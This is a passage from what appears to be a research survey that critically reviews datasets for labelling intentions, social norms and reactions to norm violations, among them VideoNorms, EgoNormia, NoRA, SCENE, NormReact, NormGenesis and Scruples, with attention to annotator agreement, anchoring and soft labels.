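People clearly agree about when things go wrong in clips that most workers accepted as containing an accident. The team removed clips in which most workers saw no failure, along with those in which the failure came at the very start or end. The figures therefore don't measure how well people distinguish an accident from a deliberate act, which an annotator needs to do with the shove and the stumble.

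The question also doesn't distinguish failure from lack of intention. In one clip, two children play a competitive game, and the loser fails even though she intended every move. The dataset also includes planning errors, where someone does what he intended but the plan was bad. And because the mark applies to a moment in the clip, it doesn't identify whose action was unintentional. For example, when someone deliberately pushes another person into a pool, only the fall is unintentional.

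Epstein and colleagues came closer to labelling foresight in a separate set of 270 clips, which they sorted by the cause of the failure. One cause was limited knowledge, such as not understanding that fire is hot. The models did comparatively badly on these clips and on those caused by a slippery surface or a bird that swooped in. They did better when several people were involved, probably because the interaction was easier to see.

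Epstein and colleagues point out that video speed strongly influences judgements of intention, and cite a 2016 study called *Slow motion increases perceived intent*. A person who lowers himself into a chair seems to be sitting down on purpose, while one who drops into it suddenly seems to have fallen. Annotators often slow a recording down to mark an exact moment, which could also make accidents look deliberate. A careful team would keep the playback speed constant for questions about intention.

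#### Why a film character acts

*MovieGraphs* (Vicol, Tapaswi and colleagues, 2017) includes motives in its annotations of 7,637 clips from 51 films. The clips average about 44 seconds. For each one, an annotator drew a graph linking the characters to their relationships, emotions and interactions, and could attach a reason to an interaction or emotion. For example, the reason for "apologizes" might be "he was late".

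One annotator worked through each film in order, so she knew what had happened to the characters before each clip. This helps with labelling motives, which often come from earlier events. A worker who saw only an apology might not know the reason for it. However, the main round produced only one person's reading of each film. Annotators then swapped films to check each other's work, but a reviewer may accept an existing explanation without thinking of alternatives, so this check doesn't measure how often two people would independently give the same reason.

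The reasons also mix different kinds of explanation. In *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, one character asks whether another is sober because "he is the driver", which is a fact about the situation. Another asks for time alone "to think", which is an aim. "He was late" explains what an apology is about but not why the character makes it. He may be sorry, or he may want to keep his job. A norm about sincere apologies would depend on that difference.

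Vicol and colleagues tested whether a model could supply plausible reasons, and asked 10 workers to rate 100 of its attempts as very relevant, semi-relevant or not relevant. At least six workers agreed on 72 of them, rating 11 very relevant, 10 semi-relevant and 51 not relevant. In the other 28 cases, there was no such majority on how well the reason suited the scene, which is easier to judge than what the character's reason was. The disagreement among the raters is still interesting, even though the model dates from 2017 and its failures no longer matter much.

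Films probably make the task easier than real life would. Writers and directors want the audience to understand why characters act, so they supply revealing dialogue, close-ups and later scenes that explain earlier ones, all of which are missing from security camera footage of a platform.

### Checking the inference against the actor

Annotators can agree about what an actor intended and still be wrong. Five annotators can all mistake a stumble for a shove, particularly if they all saw the other person fall. To measure accuracy, a team would need to compare the annotators' inferences with independent evidence of the actor's intention.

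The actor's own report is the obvious source for a label of intention, but it is hard to get for these videos. The clips in Oops! came from compilations made by other people, and film characters are fictional and can't be asked. A team that recorded volunteers could ask them soon afterwards what they were trying to do, why, and what they expected to happen. Their answers would be most reliable for harmless aims, such as which shelf they were walking towards, and least reliable for acts that break norms, because people have the strongest reasons to misreport those.

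Researchers could also assign the aim in advance. They could privately tell one volunteer to bump into a stranger on purpose and arrange for another to trip on an uneven floor, then show both recordings to annotators who don't know which is which. The researchers would know which act was deliberate without relying on anyone's honesty. This would work less well for motives, because a volunteer told to shove someone does it to follow the instruction, whatever reason is in the script.

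## VideoNorms: labelling behaviour on video

The video datasets described so far recorded what people were trying to do, or when an action went wrong, but not whether anyone had broken a norm. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labelled this in 15-second clips from four American television shows (*Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory*, *The Office* and *Suits*) and four Chinese shows of similar kinds. For each clip, a video model proposed a norm, judged whether the character had followed it and listed the evidence. People from the show's country then corrected the proposal.

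This order saves annotators a lot of work, but it also makes their answers harder to interpret. An annotator who leaves a field unchanged may agree with it, or may not have given it much thought.

### From a greeting to a label

In one clip, a woman in an office greets a man with "Hey Gorgeous, How's it going?" Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro filled in a form about the clip, and annotators saw its answers as defaults. Varimalla and colleagues used Gemini because no other large video model at the time could process picture and sound together over long stretches. The table shows Gemini's answers for the greeting and how often annotators changed each field across all the clips.

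| Field | Gemini's proposal for this clip | Changed, US | Changed, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | 0:06 to 0:07 | 2% and 3% | 5% and 12% |
| Context | A woman greets a man in an office | 5% | 57% |
| Norm category | Greeting | 15% | 51% |
| Who the norm applies to | The person who starts the greeting | 29% | 54% |
| Specific norm | In casual American settings, use informal greetings such as "Hey" or "What's up" | 17% | 58% |
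| Kept or broken | Kept | 14% | 26% |
| Verbal evidence | Her words are a relaxed greeting for people who know each other | 23% | 65% |
| Nonverbal evidence | Her tone is friendly | 20% | 54% |

Gemini chose the category from a list of ten: apology, greeting, thanks, admiration, requesting information, granting a request, rejecting a request, agreement, disagreement and farewell. The list draws on speech act theory, which treats utterances as actions such as thanking or promising. It also follows norm categories from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which prepares language data for researchers and in 2022 published annotations of Chinese material using such categories.

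All ten categories concern things people do by speaking, so the list leaves out behaviour such as jumping a queue or standing too close to someone. Gemini could, however, invent a category or answer that no norm applied. The list was too short even for conversation. "Expressing criticism" isn't one of the ten, yet it was the largest category in the unfiltered US data, at 27% of cases. The prompt gave it as an example of an invented category, which may have encouraged Gemini to use it, but the Chinese prompt gave the same example and the category made up only 4% of cases in the Chinese data.

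Three annotators per country checked every field. All were aged 25 to 29, had a bachelor's degree, had grown up with one language and had lived in the country all their lives. They first practised on 20 items, and the team reviewed their answers.

Gemini's proposal for the greeting is reasonable. An annotator could accept every field but also think that a different norm matters more, such as not commenting on a colleague's looks. The woman followed the norm about informal greetings but may have broken the one about looks, so the label depends on which norm the annotator has in mind.

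### Why the model went first

Varimalla and colleagues ran a pilot in which annotators had no proposed norms to start from. They found many candidate norms, disagreed about them and got tired. Even the greeting involves norms about how to address a colleague, whether to pay compliments at work and when to interrupt someone. If three annotators each write down one norm, they may well choose different ones. The team then can't measure whether the annotators agree that a norm was kept or broken, because each has judged the woman against a different rule. Proposing a norm gives all the annotators the same rule to consider.

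The team used 15-second clips because a clip of that length typically contains one distinct norm. Gemini nevertheless proposed about two norms per clip (514 for the 266 US clips and 501 for the 249 Chinese clips). A script cut the video at fixed intervals, so a clip can start after the event that explains what a character says.

### Agreeing on the norm and agreeing on the verdict

All three annotators agreed on the norm for 54.0% of the US items and 14.2% of the Chinese items. They changed 18% to 26% of the fields for each US show and 42% to 53% for each Chinese show. The rates by field in the table average slightly lower, so the two counts must differ somehow. By the end, the 514 US proposals had become 744 distinct pairs of category and norm (1.4 per proposal), and the 501 Chinese proposals had become 1,119 (2.2 per proposal).

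These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Annotators wrote the norm as free text, and the team counted two norms as the same only if the wording was identical. Two people who rejected Gemini's norm and replaced it with the same idea in different words would count as disagreeing.

If so, agreement on the norm mostly means that no annotator changed Gemini's sentence. US annotators changed the specific norm 17% of the time. If each of them did so independently, all three would keep it in 0.83³, or 57%, of cases, close to the 54.0% that the team found. That figure may reflect how often people accept a proposed norm more than how often they would have thought of the same one.

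The verdict is much easier to agree on once the norm is fixed. There are only two answers, and a norm as specific as "use informal greetings" leaves little to interpret. Annotators changed the verdict less often than any other field except the times and, in the US data, the context. Some of the changes to the verdict must have followed from changing the norm. For example, someone who replaces the greeting norm with one about comments on looks will probably also change "kept" to "broken".

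Varimalla and colleagues report two chance-corrected statistics for agreement on the verdict. They give free-marginal kappas of 0.89 and 0.95 in the text and list Fleiss' kappa for each show in a table. Fleiss' kappa ranges from 0.59 (*The Office*) to 0.76 (*Suits*) for the US shows and from 0.27 (*Home With Kids*) to 0.45 (*The Best Partner*) for the Chinese shows.

Free-marginal kappa should be higher than Fleiss' kappa here, because 80% of the Chinese verdicts were "kept", but the choice of formula can't explain the whole gap. The Chinese shows have an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.37. At that share of "kept" verdicts, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 80% and a free-marginal kappa of only about 0.6. The higher values therefore probably cover only the verdicts in which the annotators were judging the same norm.

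Varimalla and colleagues interpret the edit rates as a sign that Gemini does less well on Chinese culture. They may be right, since other research has found that language models do better on Western cultures, but the comparison rests on three people in each country. Chinese annotators changed even the description of the setting 57% of the time, compared with 5% for the Americans. These edits could reflect clumsy Mandarin or a habit of polishing sentences as well as cultural mistakes.

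### What models could do with the clips

After the team removed disputed items, 542 remained, 273 from US shows and 269 from Chinese ones. Varimalla and colleagues used them to test seven openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model received frames from the clip, a transcript and the norm. It had to judge whether the character followed the norm and give verbal and nonverbal evidence. GPT-5 then compared the evidence with the human-corrected version and scored it from 1 to 5. The evidence scores below cover only the 62 US items and 39 Chinese items that every model judged correctly.

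| Model | Correct verdicts, US | Correct verdicts, Chinese | Verbal / nonverbal evidence, US | Verbal / nonverbal evidence, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 73% | 63% | 2.69 / 2.07 | 3.64 / 2.66 |
| InternVL3.5 | 68% | 64% | 2.77 / 2.15 | 3.36 / 2.92 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 67% | 65% | 2.70 / 2.13 | 3.31 / 2.36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 63% | 60% | 2.79 / 2.08 | 3.18 / 2.45 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 61% | 83% | 2.43 / 2.34 | 2.23 / 1.69 |
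| InternVL3 | 57% | 34% | 2.79 / 2.44 | 3.46 / 2.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51% | 43% | 2.77 / 2.08 | 3.62 / 2.62 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score of 83% on the Chinese clips is misleading. On the unfiltered items, where 80% of the verdicts were "kept", the model found almost none of the violations when asked only for a verdict.

Varimalla and colleagues conclude that violations are harder for models to detect than compliance. Their evidence is that models get a lower F1 on violations, where F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. But F1 is naturally lower for the rarer answer. On the unfiltered Chinese items, a coin toss would score about 0.62 for compliance and 0.29 for violations. The best models scored 0.89 and 0.49, so a gap of this size doesn't show that violations are harder. If characters in workplace dramas break fewer norms, the same problem affects the finding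 that models detect violations worst in those shows.

The weakness on nonverbal evidence is more consistent, with every model scoring lower on it than on verbal evidence in both countries. In one case, the reference evidence was a man pointing at a woman, singling her out from a group in a way that could seem aggressive. The model wrote that the speaker was standing in front of seated people, which suggested an interview, and scored 1. In another, the reference evidence was a woman smiling and making eye contact with the people she was thanking, which showed sincerity. The model mentioned a smile and a friendly conversation, and scored 3.

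Some of this weakness comes from the test. The annotators and Gemini could hear the clips, whereas the tested models had only pictures and a transcript. In the greeting clip, the only nonverbal evidence is the woman's friendly tone, which the tested models couldn't hear. The instructions to the models also listed tone as verbal evidence, although the reference put it under nonverbal. More frames didn't help InternVL3.5, which scored between 2.20 and 2.27 on nonverbal evidence whether it saw 8, 16 or 32.

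Models did no better when they had to name the norm themselves, with average scores from 1.8 to 2.8 out of 5. The annotators often arrived at different norms too, so it would help to know how GPT-5 would score one annotator's norm against another's.

### Do the proposals steer the annotators?

Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's answers may have anchored the annotators, meaning that people stayed closer to those answers than they would have if they had started with a blank form. They told annotators to be critical and not to assume the generated answers were correct. But they also asked annotators to explain any answer they changed, which made agreeing quicker than disagreeing.

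The Chinese annotators changed most of the norms Gemini wrote, so they clearly didn't accept its answers automatically. The low rate of changes in the US data is harder to interpret, because Gemini may have been right about American television, or its answers may have been plausible enough that annotators didn't look for better ones.

Annotators can also stay anchored to a model's proposal when they edit it. The instructions include a clip from *The Big Bang Theory* in which one character asks another whether he understands why people don't want to play with him. Gemini classed this as a request for information that broke a norm of asking politely. Someone who hadn't seen that label would more likely call it an insult. An annotator who edits the wording may still leave the exchange under "requesting information", and her edit will be counted as a correction.

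A team could measure how the model's proposals affect annotators with fairly little work. It could give some annotators a blank form for a sample of clips, or plant wrong proposals and count how many the annotators catch. It could also show two groups proposals from different models. If the groups chose different norms for the same clips, the proposals would be the cause.

The corrections also don't show which norms Gemini missed, because the form had no page for them. Each page held one of Gemini's proposals, which annotators could replace or mark as "no norm applicable". Given the ten categories, the missing norms probably include many about distance, touch and silence, for which video would add most to a transcript.

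Television supplies many examples of norm violations, which are scarce in everyday recordings. In the unfiltered US data, 39% of the verdicts were "broken", which must be far more than in an ordinary office. But writers script violations for an audience to notice, and a sitcom character may insult a friend without losing the friendship. The team also took its scenes from YouTube clips, and people tend to post memorable moments there. A model that detects these violations might therefore miss a colleague's polite but cutting remark.

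The filter removed nearly half of the 1,015 proposals, the ones on which annotators were most divided. This makes the test cleaner but less like real life. The remaining items can't be used to measure whether a model recognises when reasonable people would disagree. For an assistant deciding whether to comment on someone's behaviour, recognising such disagreement may matter as much as judging the clear cases correctly.

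### Asking what to do next

The questions in VideoNorms are about something a character has already done, but a robot or an assistant in someone's glasses has to decide what to do. Two other datasets cover this kind of decision, using video from Ego4D, a collection of everyday scenes filmed by people wearing cameras. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) offers a choice of five actions. In *NoRA*, discussed earlier under factual labels, annotators write the possible actions themselves.

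| | VideoNorms | EgoNormia | *NoRA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Television scenes | First-person scenes from daily life | First-person scenes from daily life |
| Question | Which norm applies, and did the character keep it? | Which of five actions is best, and why? | Which next actions are reasonable, and which facts and reasons support them? |
| Who writes the first answer | Gemini | A vision-language model | People |
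| Who checks it | Three people | Two people | Other people and two models |
| Items | 542 after filtering | 1,853 | 190, plus 1,230 labelled by a model |

#### EgoNormia's five options

In one EgoNormia clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but stepping in after him is unsafe. The best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there. Norms conflict in this way in many of the questions. They fall into seven categories: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination and communication. Five of these can apply without anyone speaking, so they cover much of what the VideoNorms list leaves out.

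For each clip, a model wrote one correct action with a justification and three plausible wrong ones, with "none" as the fifth option. Language models then removed nonsensical questions and any that a model could answer without seeing the video. Two people checked the correct answer, adding one if necessary, and marked every sensible action. The team settled cases where the two disagreed. In all, it rejected 58.3% of the original items.

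People chose both the right action and the right justification 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and always choosing the same option would score 25.3%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Rezaei and colleagues improved a model's performance on new questions by 10% by giving it similar solved examples from the dataset.

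To find out why models failed, the team read their written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70% of the errors to judgements about norms, such as putting the wrong norm first, and less than 25% to misreading the picture. This only partly fits the weak results on VideoNorms, because the models there often missed what people were doing with their bodies. The analysis also relies on the models' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

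Rezaei and colleagues also report that models did badly without the video, and take this as proof that the wording of the options doesn't give the answer away. The filter guarantees much of this result, because it had already removed the questions a model could answer without the video. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 12.2% without video, well below what it would have got by always choosing one option.

#### NoRA's open question

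*NoRA* argues that many of EgoNormia's answers are wrong for the moment shown. In one clip, the person wearing the camera is mowing a lawn. EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings, which makes sense later, while NoRA's annotators thought he should finish the strip he is on. In another case, EgoNormia's answer focuses on a bottle and leaves out a child's safety. The annotators worked through each clip themselves before rating EgoNormia's labels, and they often disagreed with those labels.

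This is good evidence that two people checking a machine's answer can accept a poor one, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The annotators had just written down their own answer, so they had an anchor too, and they had instructions to think only about the immediate next step.

Their procedure reverses the order used for VideoNorms. An annotator watches about five seconds of video up to the moment of decision. She lists facts and reasons before writing at least three reasonable actions and one to avoid. She then watches what the person did and revises her answer if that changes how she understands the scene. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the result for unsupported claims, and people review anything the models flag. The annotators were university researchers, and each clip takes 30 to 45 minutes, so the first annotation alone takes roughly 95 to 140 hours for 190 clips.

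Two people annotated 20 of the clips independently. They largely agreed on the facts (0.82), the reasons (0.91) and the possible actions (0.81), but agreed less on which action they would choose (0.61).

Models get three scores between 0 and 1, for matching the reference actions, matching the facts, and linking facts and reasons to the right actions. The overall score for a clip is the cube root of their product:

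R = (actions × facts × support)^(1/3)

A model that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the three parts would get about 0.43, compared with 0.63 from an ordinary average, so it can't make up for a bad reason with a good action. GPT-5.2 did best of the 12 models, with 0.385. It scored highest on facts (0.423) and lowest on actions (0.368), as did most of the other models.

GPT-5.4 reached 0.553 when it followed the full instructions for annotators, but it had the advantage of being shown what happened next and the original EgoNormia answers. It had also been used to help check the human annotations, which may have moved them closer to how it describes scenes.

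Three people watched 30 of the clips and named one action for each. Their actions scored 0.257 on average against the reference, while models asked only for an action scored between 0.281 and 0.386 on the full set. The comparison wasn't fair, because the people wrote short answers and some didn't know the activities. In a bouldering scene, they took a huddle for a game or a group ritual, while the reference was about how the camera wearer should move through the crowd. The low score is also weak evidence that these people don't know how to behave, because it measures how close an answer comes to a few written alternatives, and people can behave well in ways that aren't among them.

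An audit of 216 model actions with low or middling scores found the same problem. Some of the actions were unreasonable, but others were sensible actions that the annotators hadn't listed, or matches that the scoring program had missed. Correcting these scoring errors raised the average match for the models' chosen actions from 0.371 to 0.448.

People scored 92.4% on EgoNormia, but on a different scale, so the two results can't be compared directly. EgoNormia's questions also gave people only five options and had already passed a check for human agreement. Some of the agreement may therefore come from being given the options, much as the VideoNorms annotators agreed more about the verdict once Gemini had supplied the norm.

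## Reactions as labels: group chats, emotions and repair

Nearly all the labels described so far come from someone outside the situation, such as a crowd worker, a researcher or a model. The people involved also judge each other. When a woman walks past a bakery queue, the other customers may complain, glare or say nothing, and their reactions are evidence of the rule in that shop. A team could record these reactions instead of asking an outsider for a verdict. Worley's plan to learn from corrections was similar but relied on one user's feedback instead of a group's.

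Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, consider an action normative if a community has a conventional pattern of sanctions behind it, which can include smiles, frowns and gossip as well as punishment. They add that what counts as a sanction is partly a convention. People may recognise ostracism almost anywhere, but an offensive hand gesture works only where others know what it means. Someone who labels reactions therefore needs to know the group's conventions.

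*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier version of this account, proposes that newcomers adopt a group's norms partly by watching it sanction others. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built simulated agents that learn this way. Each agent had a classifier that sorted behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged among these agents, but a classifier like this learns any rule the group enforces, whether or not the rule benefits anyone.

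### A hidden norm in a group chat

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether language models can pick up a norm from a group's behaviour. The benchmark is unrelated to NormBank's SCENE frame for describing situations. A model joins a chat with three or four other participants, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. The others follow a norm and react when the newcomer breaks it, but are told never to state it. Nobody tells the newcomer that there is a norm or that this is a test.

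The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. For example, some groups expect one-line answers while others expect full ones, and some meet bad news with dark jokes while others offer sympathy. A model that always behaves the same way will suit one group and annoy the other. Each scenario also specifies how the group will respond to a violation.

| Sanction | What the others do |
|---|---|
| Corrective reactions | At least two people add an emoji, such as an eye-roll |
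| Silence | Nobody replies or reacts, and the chat carries on |
| Oblique remark | Someone makes an indirect comment or asks an ironic question |
| Callout | Someone names the mistake directly |
| Change of topic | Someone moves the chat on to spare the offender embarrassment |
| Mockery | Others parody the offender's wording |

In some scenarios, another participant breaks the norm and is sanctioned before the newcomer first acts. Comparing these scenarios with the rest would be a good test of learning by watching, but Jacniacki and Bilski don't do this. They also report 21,952 valid combinations of norm, event, sanction and other settings, which can't be right because their lists allow only 15,288. The mistake shouldn't affect the results, since they used a sample of 200 combinations.

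Each of six models played 1,000 episodes of up to eight turns. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the transcripts, counting a repair if the model apologised, backed down or changed its style within three turns of a sanction. In the last column below, a negative number means that the model tended to commit fewer violations after its first one when it had seen more examples of the norm beforehand.

| Model | Repaired after a sanction | Correlation between examples and later violations |
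|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations differ reliably from zero. Jacniacki and Bilski take them as evidence of adaptation, but a negative correlation can also arise without learning if a norm happens to suit a model's habits, because the model will then break it late and rarely. However, the other four models have habits too, and their correlations are close to zero, so learning probably explains at least some of the difference.

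Models repaired 80.4% of the time after a callout but 61.4% after mockery, perhaps because they often missed the irony. All six also had trouble changing their habits, breaking the norm of formal address 27 to 44 percentage points more often than the norm of informal address. No people took the test, so it isn't clear how quickly a human newcomer would have learned the norms.

The labels are less certain than the table suggests. In one sample transcript, the hidden norm is to answer factual questions in one word or one line, and the sanction is silence. A colleague asks whether a test system is passing, and Claude Opus 4.7 explains in a sentence why the tests won't catch the bug. A second colleague then says she will run a different set of tests. Gemini labelled Claude's sentence a violation and the second colleague's message a sanction, because she had moved on without acknowledging the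 answer. It labelled Claude's next message a concise repair, although it was longer than the violation. Someone who didn't know the norm would see only a conversation about fixing a bug.

Gemini had access to the norm and the planned sanction, which may have biased it towards finding them. It identified a sanction in over 99% of the episodes with a violation, but the kind of sanction matched the plan in only 71.6% of them. When ignoring a message counts as a sanction, almost any change of subject can be labelled as one.

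### Who reacts, and how

A group's reaction also depends on who is watching. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormReact, a dataset of the reactions people expect to 450 norm violations taken from Social Chemistry 101. Its 871 raters judged three scenarios each, or about six judgements per scenario. They chose emotions for the person who broke the norm and for observers, then said what observers *would* do and what they *should* do. The last two questions apply co-author Bicchieri's concepts of empirical and normative expectations to the enforcement of norms.

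Raters expected observers to do nothing in 22% of cases when the observers were family or close friends, 38% when they were coworkers or acquaintances, and 60% when they were strangers. Expected confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. Data that recorded only actions would therefore make strangers look the most tolerant, yet anger, contempt and disgust made up 65% of the emotions expected of them, compared with 47% for close friends and family.

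The emotion figures appear to be shares of all the emotions named, so strangers may not be angrier in absolute terms. Part of the difference is because raters expected close friends and family to feel more shame, guilt and embarrassment. For example, a woman may be ashamed of her brother's behaviour as well as angry about it, and may take him aside to put it right.

Raters also expected observers to gossip but said that they shouldn't, so practice and approval differ for sanctions too.

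All six models that Rai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more sanctions than people did. The open models overpredicted gossip by as much as 66% for coworkers and acquaintances. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people favoured restraint in both cases. The models rarely predicted that observers would feel shame or guilt.

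The human answers are also predictions, and Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If these raters did, real strangers do nothing in more than 60% of cases, and the models are further from reality than the comparison shows.

### What happens after the rebuke

After a sanction, the offender may apologise, make excuses or offer to put things right. *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) includes this stage in a set of 10,800 dialogues that GPT-4.1 wrote in American English, Chinese and Korean. The set is split equally between dialogues in which the speakers follow a norm, dialogues in which someone breaks one, and dialogues in which someone breaks one and then repairs the damage.

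*RENOVI* (2024), an earlier dataset, covered ways of remedying violations in conversation. It also labelled how serious a violation's effects would be, such as upsetting the listener or damaging the relationship. The team tried several schemes before settling on two levels, high and low, to get annotators to agree.

In NormGenesis, a language model labelled each turn and experts checked the labels. Every turn has a norm label (adhered, violated or not relevant), one of 11 reaction labels and a short explanation. The reaction labels include apology, justification, criticism, thanks and empathy, but not anger, shame or embarrassment. A single reaction label has to cover both what the speaker intends and what she feels.

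In one English dialogue, a student called Alex interrupts a professor, Dr Patel. She pauses and raises an eyebrow, but Alex keeps writing. Both turns have the label "not relevant" because nobody speaks. Dr Patel then says that she hadn't finished, which counts as criticism, and Alex apologises. The labels therefore omit her first sign of disapproval and Alex's failure to notice it. A model trained on them could learn to respond to explicit complaints but not to notice silent disapproval.

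Hong and colleagues compared how speakers made amends in the three languages. The most common order in English was explanation, apology and then compensation, in 33% of the repair dialogues. In Chinese the apology came before the explanation (29%), and in Korean empathy came first, followed by apology and explanation (32%). GPT-4.1 wrote every line, so these figures show how it portrays the three cultures, though Hong and colleagues interpret them as cultural differences. Some of the norms the model was given also specify how to apologise. One Korean norm, for example, is to apologise to a superior at once, without excuses.

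The team also trained two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one on NormGenesis and the other on NormDial, an older set of dialogues about norms. People preferred the NormGenesis model's responses in 82% of 100 difficult situations. Hong and colleagues credit the repair dialogues, but the two datasets differ in other ways, including how the teams refined them. Training on NormGenesis with and without the repair dialogues would have been a better test of their effect.

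Human raters agreed well about the quality of the dialogues, with chance-corrected agreement scores of 0.81 for Korean and 0.72 for Chinese. Hong and colleagues report no agreement score for the labels on individual turns.

### What silence can mean

SCENE treats ignoring a message as a possible sanction, while NormReact treats doing nothing as the absence of one. Either interpretation can be right, depending on the group and on why people said nothing.

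Silence does carry some information. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found that people thought a norm against littering was less likely to exist after they saw someone litter, and more likely again once they saw someone enforce it. How far a learner should adjust depends on who was watching. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief that a norm forbids some act, then sees a stranger ignore it. If strangers ignore 60% of violations, as NormReact's raters expected, and 95% of acts that no norm forbids (an invented figure), her new belief should be:

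P(norm | silence) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

If a close friend of the offender says nothing, the 0.60 becomes 0.22 and her belief falls to 0.19. A stranger's objection would raise her belief to 0.89. One rebuke from a stranger therefore changes her belief much more than one silence, and a model that gives them equal weight will predict that many real norms don't exist.

This calculation requires an estimate of how often people in that position speak up, and fear can make them do so less often. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that gossip and exclusion avoid direct contact with the offender and carry less risk of retaliation. An employee who says nothing about her manager's joke may complain to a friend that evening. Groups can also punish people who stay silent. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language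 Models* (2026) includes test stories in which a bystander sanctions both the offender and the people who let the offence pass.

### Who gets rebuked

In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected reports of 1,507 norm violations from 257 people. People were more likely to confront the offender when they had more power, and to gossip when they had less. They were also more likely to gossip when the violation was severe. Some of the strongest disapproval may therefore happen out of the offender's hearing, where a recording of the encounter would miss it.

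These findings suggest that people rebuke those of low status more readily in public, because they feel safer confronting them. Molho and colleagues didn't compare reactions to the same act by people of different status, so they didn't test this directly. NormReact made that comparison for gender, by swapping the names in each scenario, and found no robust difference in the reactions people expected. We can infer little about status from that result, and Rai and colleagues concede that changing a name may have been too weak a cue. If the bias is real, a model trained on public rebukes could learn that an intern mustn't interrupt but a director may, even in a group whose members all resent the director's interruptions.

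### Norms that nobody breaks

When everyone follows a norm, the transcript contains no violations and no sanctions. In another of SCENE's sample chats, people must mark their jokes, for example with an emoji. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no jokes, so it didn't break the norm or draw a reaction, and we can't tell from the transcript whether it had noticed the norm. Both measures in the table leave out episodes like this, including any in which a model learned the norm by watching and never broke it.

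*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) proposes, based on simulated agents, that taboos with no direct effect on anyone's welfare can help a group by giving its members more chances to see and practise punishment. Minor rules that people often break might dominate a dataset of real sanctions too.

### Invented reactions

None of the three main datasets records how a real group responded. Gemini wrote the group's reactions in SCENE, GPT-4.1 wrote those in NormGenesis, and NormReact's raters imagined theirs. In NormReact, models predicted more punishment than people did, so the reactions in SCENE and NormGenesis may overstate it. SCENE's participants were also told to sanction violations, and a third of NormGenesis's dialogues had to end in repair, whereas real offenders can ignore a complaint or never hear of it.

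Recording real chats would remove the invented reactions but leave the silences unexplained, unless the team also asked members why they hadn't replied to a message. Members might say the message annoyed them, they were afraid to object, or they hadn't seen it.

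## Whose judgement counts: Scruples and D3CODE

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other members reply with a verdict. The forum had already supplied many of the situations in Social Chemistry 101. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 32,766 of these anecdotes with 626,714 verdicts. It kept the number of votes for each verdict, so the dataset shows how members split as well as which verdict was most common.

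Members choose between five verdicts. They blame the other person in 54% of cases, the author in 30%, nobody in 9% and everybody in 5%, and they ask for more information in 2%. In one anecdote, the author said "Sorry, not interested" to an insurance salesperson and closed the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven members who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson. They had heard only the author's side, which may be one reason why members blame authors less often than the other person overall.

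### What majority voting does to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of members say an author was wrong and 40% say she wasn't. A majority vote turns this into a label of 100/0, while a soft label keeps it at 60/40. The difference matters because training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For two possible answers it is

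loss = −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the shares in the label, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the model predicts. The table shows the loss for four predictions.

| Predicted probability that the author is wrong | Loss with the majority label (100/0) | Loss with the soft label (60/40) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

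Training on the majority label pushes the model towards 99% on a question that splits people, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. If the model is trained on the soft label instead, the loss is lowest at 60% and much higher at 99%.

Even with soft labels, a single probability can be ambiguous. A prediction of 50% could mean that members will probably split evenly, or that they will probably all agree but it is unclear on which answer. Lourie and colleagues therefore also tried a Dirichlet output, in which the model predicts a probability distribution over possible splits. This distribution is concentrated near 50% if an even split is likely, and near both 0% and 100% if agreement is likely but the answer is uncertain.

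### The best score a model could reach

In the 60/40 example, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.67. A team therefore can't judge a score without knowing how divided people are. Lourie and colleagues estimate the best possible score with a method they call BEST, which has four steps:

1. Treat the verdicts on an anecdote as a random sample from a larger community whose true split is unknown.
2. Use all the anecdotes together to estimate how common each kind of split is.
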